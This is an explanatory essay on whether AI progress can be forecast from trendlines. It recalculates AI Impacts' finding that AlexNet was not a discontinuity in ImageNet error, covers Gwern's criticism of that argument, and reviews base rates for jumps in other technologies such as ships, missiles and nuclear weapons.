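# Forecasting AI from trendlines: the AI Impacts argument and its critics

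## What the dispute is about

Much forecasting of artificial intelligence rests on trendlines. A forecaster fits a line or curve to past values of a metric, such as an error rate or a chess rating, and extends it to predict later values. The best-known example outside AI is Moore's law, the long and steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The method takes little effort and requires no theory of how the technology works.

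People disagree about whether trendlines can be used to forecast AI, and one small exchange covers most of the disagreement. In 2020 a research group called AI Impacts reported that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the deep learning boom, had not put image recognition more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. In November 2021 Gwern Branwen, a writer who had argued that neural networks gain new abilities as they grow, dismissed this kind of argument as "sheer numerology".

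### ImageNet and AlexNet

The ImageNet challenge was an annual competition, beginning in 2010, for programs that name what is in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. Entrants trained their programs on more than a million photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories, then ran them on new photographs whose labels the organisers kept back.

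Labelling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each picture had one label even when it showed several things. A photograph of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled "strawberry", and a program had no way to determine which fruit had been labelled. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and accepted the answer if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of test pictures for which none did. Five random picks from the list would give an error of 99.5%.

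The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners used broadly the same method. Engineers designed rules by hand for turning a picture into numbers that describe its edges and textures, and a statistical classifier called a support vector machine learned which numbers went with which label.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the program that people now call AlexNet. Its error was 16.4%. The runner-up, still using hand-designed features, managed 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. (Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which is the figure for a version that also trained on extra pictures.)

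AlexNet was a convolutional neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and adjustable numbers called parameters set how strongly each unit affects units in the next layer. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the parameters so that it makes fewer mistakes. "Convolutional" means that a layer applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a pattern learned in one part of the picture can be recognised anywhere in it. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and it learned its features from the raw colour values of the pixels. The basic design dated from the 1980s, but since then ImageNet had supplied enough labelled pictures, and graphics cards built for video games enough computing power, to train such a large network.

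Other teams quickly switched to convolutional networks, which made up the vast majority of entries in 2013 and nearly all of them in 2014. The best error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point", and most histories date the boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) from that year, because researchers soon applied the same approach to speech, games and language.

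### Why AI Impacts asked about jumps

AI Impacts studies the likely effects of human-level AI. Its co-founder Katja Grace is its lead researcher, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. AI Impacts is probably best known for surveying AI researchers about their own forecasts, as in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

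One of AI Impacts' ongoing questions is how much warning people should expect before disruptive change. Other technologies offer a rough guide. If they mostly improve at close to their past pace, AI may too, and people watching the trends will have some warning. If they often leap decades ahead at once, powerful AI might arrive with very little. For the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), Grace and others gathered cases from ships, bridges, explosives, superconductors and other technologies, to use the frequency of leaps as a starting expectation for AI. They thought the answer mattered for safety because a leap would make it more likely that advanced AI came sooner than predicted and shifted power abruptly. A leap would also change which research is worth doing, since studying when present trends reach human level is of little use if progress is about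 to jump ahead of them.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts started from a low probability of a large leap, found none of the arguments for treating AI as an exception convincing, and called the matter an open question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the broad abilities of a person. The group said its view would shift if there had been a substantial leap in recent AI progress on a metric that people had already been working to improve. ImageNet error was such a metric, and AlexNet was the obvious candidate for a leap.

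### The terms, on one made-up series

Suppose programs take a test every year, and the best scores in years 1 to 5 are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The trendline rises two points a year. Here are four ways the next five years could go.

| What happens | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Discontinuity | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 |
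| Break in trend | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
| Sigmoid | 19.5 | 20.5 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts a metric years ahead of its past trend, and measures its size in those years. In the table, the score rises by two points a year until it jumps from 18 to 44 in one year, then returns to the old rate. The 26-point jump equals 13 years of progress at that rate, and one of those years was due anyway, so the discontinuity is 12 years. This would count, since AI Impacts' lowest threshold is ten years. It would also be what the group calls robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past, because the five earlier scores lie exactly on a line. The same jump might not be robust if the earlier record were irregular or very short.

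A break in trend is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Here the rate goes from two points a year to six. No single year's rise is dramatic. The rise from 18 to 24 in year 6 puts the score only two years ahead of the old trend, far below the threshold for a discontinuity. Yet by year 10 the score is 48, which the old trend would have reached in year 20. A break can happen with a discontinuity or, as here, without one, so someone who measured only the jump in year 6 would miss the larger change.

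A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The five early scores could come from the middle of one, if the slow start happened before anyone kept records. We can't tell from those scores whether progress will follow the sigmoid or one of the other three futures in the table, which is a problem for anyone who forecasts from the line alone.

### The two positions

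AI Impacts argues that large leaps ahead of trend are uncommon in technology generally, and that AlexNet, whose gain equaled three to six years of earlier progress depending on how one plots the error, was not one of them. It concludes that forecasters should expect AI to stay fairly close to its trendlines unless they have a specific reason to predict a leap. The claim is about predictability, so an advance could transform an industry and still arrive at about the time the trendline suggested.

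Gwern argues that trends don't continue on their own. Progress comes from particular methods that improve and then level off, so a trend lasts only if somebody finds the next method in time. Error on ImageNet kept falling because neural networks replaced support vector machines, which never solved it. Reporting afterwards that the trend held amounts, in Gwern's words, to saying that "the trend continued because the trend continued", and it omits the discovery that a forecaster most needed to know about. Gwern adds that the smooth metrics are often the wrong ones. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, can fall steadily while abilities that nobody was tracking appear without warning.

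### What AI Impacts wrote, and what Gwern made of it

Gwern's comment appeared beneath a published conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two writers on AI risk who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance. In it, Gwern attributes to AI Impacts "etc" arguments like "deep learning is unimportant because look, ImageNet follows a trendline". The wording is Gwern's caricature, and Gwern gave no reference. The likely target is *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, which AI Impacts (2020) published in February 2020 and last revised that April, about nineteen months before Gwern's comment.

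The word "unimportant" is Gwern's. AI Impacts does not judge AlexNet's importance on its AlexNet page, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that AlexNet "made important progress" on labelling images, though it came only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Grace also treats importance and discontinuity as separate matters. She says penicillin was plainly a big deal for people with syphilis, but she and her colleagues found no jump in any of the syphilis figures they checked. The group's page on AGI lists a view, held by some people, that deep learning may already be the one method AGI needs, with only more hardware and some adjustment to come. The group was not persuaded that this made a leap likely. If the view were true, deep learning would be important, but progress might still be smooth.

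The phrase "follows a trendline" is also inaccurate, though less so. AI Impacts put AlexNet ahead of the trendline and said only that the gap was less than ten years. It had data from only two earlier competitions, and it called the past trend "very short" and its shape "entirely ambiguous". Such a trend is weak support for any strong conclusion, including the one Gwern objects to.

Still, the paraphrase is partly right. The AlexNet page reports only that AlexNet was not a discontinuity. Its data end in 2012, so they cannot show that nearly every team changed its method within two years, or that the winning error more than halved again in that time. The group did record changes of pace for other technologies. In its account of superconductors, the highest working temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The AlexNet page has no such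 figure and doesn't explain why the error was falling. Grace's remark about important progress is in a separate post, so someone who read only the AlexNet page could easily think that nothing much had happened.

A commenter in that discussion had just drawn nearly this conclusion about a different system, GPT-3 (OpenAI's large language model of 2020). The commenter had plotted perplexity over time, found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, and said that this was not all that impressive. Gwern was replying to that comment. Later in the exchange, the commenter explained that the point had been only about predictability, and that GPT-3 was interesting in its own right. It was therefore tempting to infer "no big deal" from "close to the trend", and Gwern was right to attack that inference but wrong to blame AI Impacts for it.

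### Three questions in one

The two sides disagree partly because they are often answering different questions. AI Impacts' measurement bears on whether a trendline will continue. Gwern mostly asks why it has continued and what it implies about things nobody has plotted. A good answer to one of these questions may not help with the others.

At the end of 2011, a forecaster would have had two winning error rates to work from, each the share of photographs that a program got wrong. Extending the line would have correctly predicted a fall in 2012, but too small a one. It would not have shown that hand-designed features were about to lose to a neural network, a change that soon determined what skills and hardware the field needed. Even a forecaster who foresaw both the fall and its cause would have learned nothing from the chart about programs that hold a conversation, because it covered only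 errors on photographs.

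## Measuring a jump: the AlexNet calculation

AI Impacts' finding about AlexNet comes from a short calculation on three error rates. The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how much it proves, because the answer depends heavily on one year's results and covers a single year's gain.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure the group had settled on by December 2019, which is outlined below.

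1. The researchers choose a metric. Someone suggests a technology that may have leapt ahead, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and they look for a quantity that the leap ought to have changed, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They pass over quantities that would jump for dull reasons, like the rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street.
2. They collect past values of the metric and record the best one known at each date.
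3. They work out the past rate of progress. This means deciding whether the record looks like a straight line or an exponential (a curve that changes by the same percentage each year), then taking the average rate between some earlier value and the last value before the advance. They do not fit a line through all the points.
4. They divide the size of the advance by that rate, which gives the number of years of ordinary progress it was worth.
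5. They subtract the years that actually passed since the last value. What remains is the size of the discontinuity.

In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the metric would be at 610 now and would take another 95 years to reach 800, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Steps 4 and 5 give the same answer, since 200 units is 100 years of progress and five of those years have passed. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a metric that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as discontinuous.

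Above a hundred years, AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large. A researcher also judges whether each one is robust.

The group also requires at least two earlier values, since a single value has no rate of change. This rule would exclude another of AlexNet's results from the same competition, which had only one earlier value. In 2011 the ImageNet organisers added a task in which programs also had to draw a box around the object they named. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the best error on that task was 42.5% in 2011 and 34.2% in 2012, when AlexNet won it. The task of only naming the object had two earlier results, the minimum the rule allows.

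### Three answers from three numbers

The best top-5 errors among programs trained only on the images the organisers supplied were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. ImageNet's official scores for 2010 and 2012, 28.19% and 16.42%, match these figures after rounding.

The competitions were a year apart, so the whole procedure reduces to one line:

discontinuity in years = (gain from 2011 to 2012) ÷ (gain from 2010 to 2011) − 1

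Raw error fell 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points, to 16.4%, which equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. One year had passed, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead, which AI Impacts rounds to three.

However, extending raw error in a straight line is odd. AI Impacts points out that cutting error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The group therefore repeated the calculation on two transformed versions of the error, which it thought more likely to change at a steady rate.

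One measure is the base-2 logarithm of the error, which falls by one each time the error halves. A straight line on this measure means that the error shrinks by the same percentage every year. The other is the reciprocal, 1/error, which is the average number of photographs per mistake. It was 3.5 for the 2010 winner and 6.1 for AlexNet. A straight line on the reciprocal means that it grows by the same amount every year.

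| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years of progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Log base 2 of error | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts reports these same figures of three, four and six years. It considers the three-year figure, which comes from raw error, the least plausible, so its better estimates are four and six years.

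The three curves predict similar error rates for 2012, at 23.4% on raw error, 23.6% on the logarithm and 23.8% on the reciprocal. AlexNet beat all of them by about seven points. The curves would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% in about 2015, 2016 and 2018 respectively. AI Impacts called the trend's shape ambiguous because all three curves fit the two data points from before AlexNet exactly, so those points can't show which date is best.

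### How hard was the test to pass?

AlexNet's failure to clear the threshold on raw error is uninformative, because the 2011 results already meant that no program could clear it in 2012. Error had fallen 2.4 points in a year, from 28.2% to 25.8%. At that rate, a program that labelled every photograph correctly in 2012 would have gained 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress. Subtracting the one year of progress expected by then leaves 9.75, which is below the threshold.

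A program could pass the other two versions. To be more than ten years ahead, it had to make eleven years of progress in one. That meant an error below about 9.7% using the logarithm, or below about 13.3% using the reciprocal.

Later winners give some idea of how demanding those figures were. The best program had an error of 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. If the 2013 winner had been entered a year early, it would have counted as a discontinuity on the reciprocal (13 years) but not on the logarithm (8 years). So the finding that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead rules out only an extreme outcome, in which it did in one step what the whole field, having adopted its approach, needed one or two more years to do.

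AlexNet was further from a large discontinuity, one of more than a hundred years. Even using the reciprocal of the error rate, the most generous measure, it would have needed an error of 2.7%, which the 2015 winner did not reach.

A robust discontinuity was also unlikely, because the record had only two points, about as few as the method allows. Even if the calculation had put AlexNet thirteen years ahead of the trend, a careful researcher would probably have marked the result as not robust.

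### How easily the answer moves

The formula divides by the gain from 2010 to 2011, which was only 2.4 points. A small change to that gain has a large effect on the result, so it matters what the 2.4 points consisted of.

The gain from 2010 to 2011 was the difference between two teams' best efforts. The 2010 winner came from the electronics company NEC and two American universities. The 2011 winner came from Xerox's European research centre, which had been the runner-up in 2010 with an error of 33.6%. Russakovsky and colleagues list eleven teams for 2010 and four for 2011. If NEC's team had not entered in 2010, the best error that year would have been 33.6%, the gain to 2011 would have been 7.8 points, and AlexNet would have been between zero and two years ahead. If Xerox had not entered in 2011, the best entry would have been the University of Amsterdam's, at 31.0%, which is worse than the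 2010 winner's. The best result to date would not have improved, and the formula would have required dividing by zero.

A less drastic change is enough to reverse the verdict. The best error rate among programs with hand-designed features fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012. If these programs had improved steadily, the 2011 winner would have scored 27.2%. With only that score changed, AlexNet comes out 9.8 years ahead on raw error, 13 on the logarithm and 18 on the reciprocal.

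| | Raw error | Log error | 1/error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As AI Impacts calculated it | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet's entry with extra training pictures (15.3%) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| No NEC team in 2010 (best error 33.6%) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2011 winner at 27.2% | 9.8 | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| No Xerox team in 2011 (best error still 28.2%) | no answer | no answer | no answer |

Luck in the choice of test photographs could not have produced the hypothetical 2011 error of 27.2%. The test set had 100,000 photographs, and for a 2012 entry with an error near 26%, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that chance could shift the result by about half a point either way (a 99.9% confidence interval). A difference of 1.4 points is well outside that range.

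The test also changed from year to year. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the number of categories and pictures stayed about the same. They are surely right for a fall from 28% to 7%, but the changes could matter for a gain of 2.4 points. Xerox's error rate rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012, with a partly different team, while Amsterdam's fell from 31.0% to 29.6%. It is hard to tell from these results whether the test got harder, but a shift of about a point in either direction would not be surprising.

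Using AlexNet's 15.3% entry, which was trained on extra pictures, makes much less difference. That entry fits AI Impacts' rule of taking the best known value at each date, but the 16.4% entry is more consistent with the earlier winners, and Russakovsky and colleagues use only supplied data when they compare years. AI Impacts has used both figures, 16.4% in the AlexNet calculation and 15.3% in a later comparison of programs with people. With 15.3%, AlexNet is roughly three, five and seven years ahead, and the verdict doesn't change.

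The choice between AlexNet's two entries barely affects the answer, the choice of curve doubles it, and one different result in 2010 or 2011 can put it almost anywhere from zero upwards. AI Impacts' "three to six years" is the range across three ways of drawing a curve through the same two points. I would not read it as a range of uncertainty, because it leaves out the much larger doubt about whether those points show the field's usual pace.

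### What happened after 2012

AI Impacts' data stop with AlexNet. The competition continued, and from 2012 it used the same pictures and categories each year. ImageNet's announcement of the 2015 contest says the data "will remain unchanged". The later scores are therefore easier to compare with one another than the first three are.

Clarifai, a company that averaged the answers of several convolutional networks, won in 2013, and Google's GoogLeNet won in 2014. A Microsoft team won in 2015 with ResNet, a network 152 layers deep. The team's error was 3.57%, which the scores posted by ImageNet confirm. *Deep Residual Learning*, the slides in which He, Zhang and colleagues presented ResNet, shows the winners in one chart under the title "Revolution of Depth".

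The third column of the table below is each year's best error divided by the previous year's. The last column extends the straight line drawn through the log errors for 2010 and 2011.

| Year | Best error | Ratio to previous year | Old trendline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.91 | – |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.64 | 23.6% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.71 | 21.6% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 0.57 | 19.8% |
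| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.53 | 18.1% |

Before AlexNet, the error fell to about 0.91 of its previous value in a year. From 2012 to 2015, it fell to about 0.60 of its previous value each year on average. AlexNet's cut in 2012 was unremarkable compared with those of the next three years, two of which were proportionally larger. By 2015 the best error was about a fifth of what the old trendline implied for that year, and the trendline would not have reached that error until 2033.

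The trend breaks on all three measures, but the size of the break varies widely. Progress after 2012 was 1.8 times as fast as before when measured by raw error, almost six times as fast by the logarithm of the error, and about 22 times as fast by its reciprocal.

AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity would have missed this change even with the later data. The group does not assume a new, faster trend after one surprising result, but generally does from the third point. When that rule is applied to log error, the 2013 winner is still measured against the old rate and comes out 2.8 years ahead. By 2014 the faster rate has become the trend, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 are each less than a year ahead of it. No single winner is close to ten years ahead, yet by 2015 the field was 18 years ahead of its 2011 trend. AI Impacts designed the method to find abrupt jumps, so it works as intended here,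 but a list of discontinuities would mislead someone who wanted to know whether AlexNet changed the course of image recognition.

The break depends on the same shaky gain from 2010 to 2011 as everything else, but much less heavily. For the faster pace to have been normal all along, the 2011 winner would have needed an error of about 17%, close to what AlexNet achieved a year later. No plausible change in the entrants or the list of categories explains the nine-point gap between that figure and the winner's actual error. Even if NEC's team had been absent in 2010, the error would have fallen only to 0.77 of its previous value in 2011. In 2012, the best hand-designed program did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. A longer record would help, and a smaller competition called PASCAL VOC ran from 2005, but it had only 20 categories, so its scores cannot simply be added to the start of ImageNet's.

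The fast pace did not last either. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2017 as 2.25%, after which the organisers retired the contest. From 2015 to 2017 the error shrank to about 0.79 of its previous value each year, slower than in the three years before but still faster than in 2011. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a similar pattern by comparing programs with people. Five people, a mix of the group's own researchers and their friends, took the test and got a median of 81% right, which AlexNet was the first program in the contest to beat. Three years later, programs passed the better of two trained human annotators, whose error was 5.1%. The group adds that progress was slower after that. AI Impacts did therefore notice the fast progress after AlexNet, but on a page written for a different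 purpose and published eight months after its discontinuity verdict.

### What a forecaster could do with the verdict

AlexNet was about four years ahead of trend on log error, too little to count as a discontinuity, but the old rate of progress was still a poor guide to the next few years. A forecaster at the end of 2012 who started from AlexNet's 16.4% error and shrank it to 0.91 of its value each year, as the old trend implied, would have predicted a best error of 12.6% in 2015. The 2013 winner had already done better than that.

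A forecaster who included AlexNet in the trend would have done better. Extending the average rate on log error from 2010 to 2012 gives 7.3% for 2015, which is still twice the true figure. The same calculation on raw error gives minus 1.3%, which illustrates why AI Impacts distrusted straight lines on that scale. Nobody could have known in 2012 that the quicker pace would hold, since one fast year might have been a lucky one-off. The three error rates don't show why the error had dropped or whether the same source would bring further gains, and a forecaster would have needed a view on both.

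The calculation is better suited to judging a forecast made at the end of 2011. A forecaster who then expected the next winner to land within ten years of the trendline would have been right on all of AI Impacts' curves, although on raw error no result could have proved the forecast wrong. AI Impacts' larger question is how often technologies leap decades ahead at once, and AlexNet is one case without such a leap. It should count for less than a case with a long, regular record, because a record of two contests in a changing competition could hardly have shown a convincing leap, whatever AlexNet had scored.

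## How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

To estimate how often technologies jump ahead of their trends, a forecaster needs a base rate, meaning how often this happened in comparable past cases. One case like AlexNet can't provide that, and AI Impacts' wider investigation is the main attempt to do so.

### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped ahead of their trends. The researchers listed candidates, searched online for more, and in 2015 offered readers a bounty for suggestions. This produced 21 case studies. Some of these have several metrics (for tall structures, the group tracked four height records), so there are 38 trends in all.

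The researchers measured each advance the same way they measured AlexNet's. In the table below, "substantial" means more than ten years ahead of trend and "large" means more than a hundred.

| | Substantial | Large | Robust, any size | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

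There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can jump ahead of several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, jumped ahead of the trend in three of the four height records. The other nine events in the bottom right corner are the steamship Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, a German long-range gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

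More than three quarters of the discontinuities fail the robustness test. Columbus's second voyage, for example, appears 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speed, but there were hardly any earlier crossings to form a trend.

Grace's April 2020 post gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening, but its summary and the group's main page both give 38. The 37 seems to be a slip, because the post reports that 53% of trends had a discontinuity, which matches 20 out of 38 (20 out of 37 would be 54%).

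Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust discontinuity. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it calls this figure a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general. If only one technology in ten looked likely enough to contain a jump to be worth investigating, and the other nine had no jumps, the true rate would be about 3%. But Grace reports that the group found many discontinuities where it wasn't particularly looking for them, and she concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

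The 32% also covers whatever stretch of history AI Impacts had data for, sometimes thousands of years, while forecasters usually care about the next few years. The average rate is 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. Poorly recorded centuries pull that average down, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher. Although large robust discontinuities are rare in any given year, they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

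### Planes and missiles

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives their average speed as 106 knots. The fastest ships had gone from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. The plane added 80 knots, or about 361 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the ten years since the last record gives the paper's figure of a 351-year discontinuity.

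Yet aircraft had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that record-breaking liners averaged by 1909. Grace points out that if the plane had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing needs a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes grew faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, and once their range was long enough, the record reflected all of that improvement at once.

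The intercontinental missile had to clear a similar threshold, and its physics made a jump hard to avoid. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees (the angle that carries it furthest) covers a distance R at a horizontal speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles this is about 6,900 knots, and Grace estimates about 7,000. A much slower missile would have fallen into the sea. In 1945 the record for carrying a weapon across the ocean was 288 knots. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of trend.

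Grace thinks people could have predicted this jump. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone who plotted both could have estimated when a rocket would be fast enough to reach another continent, and expected the record to jump then. A forecaster who looked only at the record would have seen nothing unusual until the jump. This is a practical reason to check whether a method not yet on a trendline's chart is improving quickly, and what is keeping it off.

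### Nuclear weapons

The earlier trend in explosive power gave no sign of the jump that came with nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives per unit of weight from about half that of TNT to nearly twice it. The nuclear bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, and by 1960 the ratio was five million, according to Grace (2015) in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

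That number is only rough, because it depends on the shape of the trend. With the round figures above, an exponential trend gives about 5,600 years and a straight line gives three million. On either curve, no plausible continuation of past progress comes close to the bomb.

Earlier explosives released the energy of chemical bonds, while nuclear weapons release the energy that holds atomic nuclei together, which is vastly greater for the same weight, so improving chemical explosives would never have led to nuclear weapons. Grace also notes the huge spending on the Manhattan Project (about $23 billion in 2018 dollars) and the need for a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* recounts that even physicists mostly thought the bombs impossible a few years before the first ones were built, and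 that once governments took the possibility seriously, they judged it worth a significant fraction of national income. A forecaster would have needed to follow nuclear physics, because the record of explosives contained no sign of nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons jumped ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight. AI Impacts found no clear gain in power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post by another writer, similarly estimates that during the war a nuclear weapon cost about as much as conventional explosives of the same power. It also estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred weapons, nuclear bombing was an order of magnitude cheaper than firebombing. Measured by cost, the bomb looks more like the start of very fast progress than a discontinuity.

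### The Great Eastern

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Their tonnage, a measure of carrying capacity, rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The Great Eastern's tonnage was 22,990, almost six times the 1855 figure. At 0.43% a year, that increase would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the ship was 416 years ahead of the trend, which is the size of the discontinuity.

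Constant percentage growth doesn't describe the warships very well, however. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports that they fit a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern is only 11 or 13 years ahead of this curve, depending on whether one measures tonnage or weight, and the smaller jumps among the warships shrink to less than ten years.

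The drop from 400 years to a dozen is partly an artefact of the hyperbola. A trendline that reaches infinity in about a decade predicts ships of every size within that decade, so no ship could have been much further ahead of it. The hyperbola was also a very bad forecast. In 1858 it predicted ships of unlimited size by 1870, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

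In *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated from the Great Eastern's length, which was almost double that of earlier ships, that it was about 40 years ahead of its time. The estimates for this ship are therefore 12, 40 or 400 years, depending on the measure and the curve. It never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss until its owners sold it for laying cable. The ship changed rather little even though it was an enormous discontinuity, unlike AlexNet, which changed its field without being one.

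### Jumps and faster growth

Grace noticed that a jump is often the start of a new growth rate. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a discontinuity, and 14 of those had a relatively sharp change in growth rate that coincided with one. Only one of the other 18 trends had such a change at any point.

The rate of progress could change greatly. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year before a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a new one in 1956, and by 129 miles an hour each year afterwards. The record brightness of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until flashes made with argon gas in 1943, then by about 90% a year on average over the next 65 years, as lasers arrived.

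If this pattern is real, a forecaster who has just seen a leap should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace. Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions. The Djoser pyramid was 62.5 metres tall, against 13 metres for the previous record, and Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century. But nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. Image recognition after 2012 is a different kind of exception, because the pace changed lastingly even though no advance was large enough to count as a jump.

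### A less selective sample

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by Sempere, tries to avoid the selection problem by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read up on each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever leapt ahead of its trend. Nineteen had, thirteen might have and eighteen probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 had made "big" leaps, including printing, aluminium, radar and nuclear weapons. This gives a prior, meaning a probability held before looking at the specific evidence, of 24% for a big leap.

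Sempere then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or roughly 10%. Sempere also counted the years from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, to its first big leap. The average was 88 years, so a technology that leaps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average, although the two calculations have little in common.

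For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity at some point, and assumed that if one is going to happen, the chance is about 2% a year. Together, these give a chance of between 5% and 6% over a decade. Sempere cited GPT-3 as a possible recent leap, and admitted that the adjustment came from forecasting experience, not a principled method.

The comments under the post raise several objections:

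- An AI Impacts researcher thought the 10% might be too high. The group's 32% is the share of strong suspects that turned out to have a large, robust jump, whereas Sempere had estimated how many technologies would be strong suspects in the first place. Of Sempere's 50, AI Impacts had looked into eight and found jumps in three, all large and robust. But entries such as "robotics" cover many technologies, and a broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked, and found big leaps equally common in broad and narrow fields, at 24%.
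- Another commenter disputed that GPT-3 was a leap, because OpenAI had built it by spending more along a trend that was already known. The same commenter worked out how far a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could get ahead. It might cost $1 trillion, against about $100 million for the largest AI projects of the time, and at the pace at which computing for AI was then growing, that was worth slightly under four years.
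- A third thought the whole distinction nearly useless. Given enough archives and hindsight, someone can find a smooth line behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. This commenter wanted to know whether a change was abrupt for the people it affected, and asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the point of view of the Aztecs.

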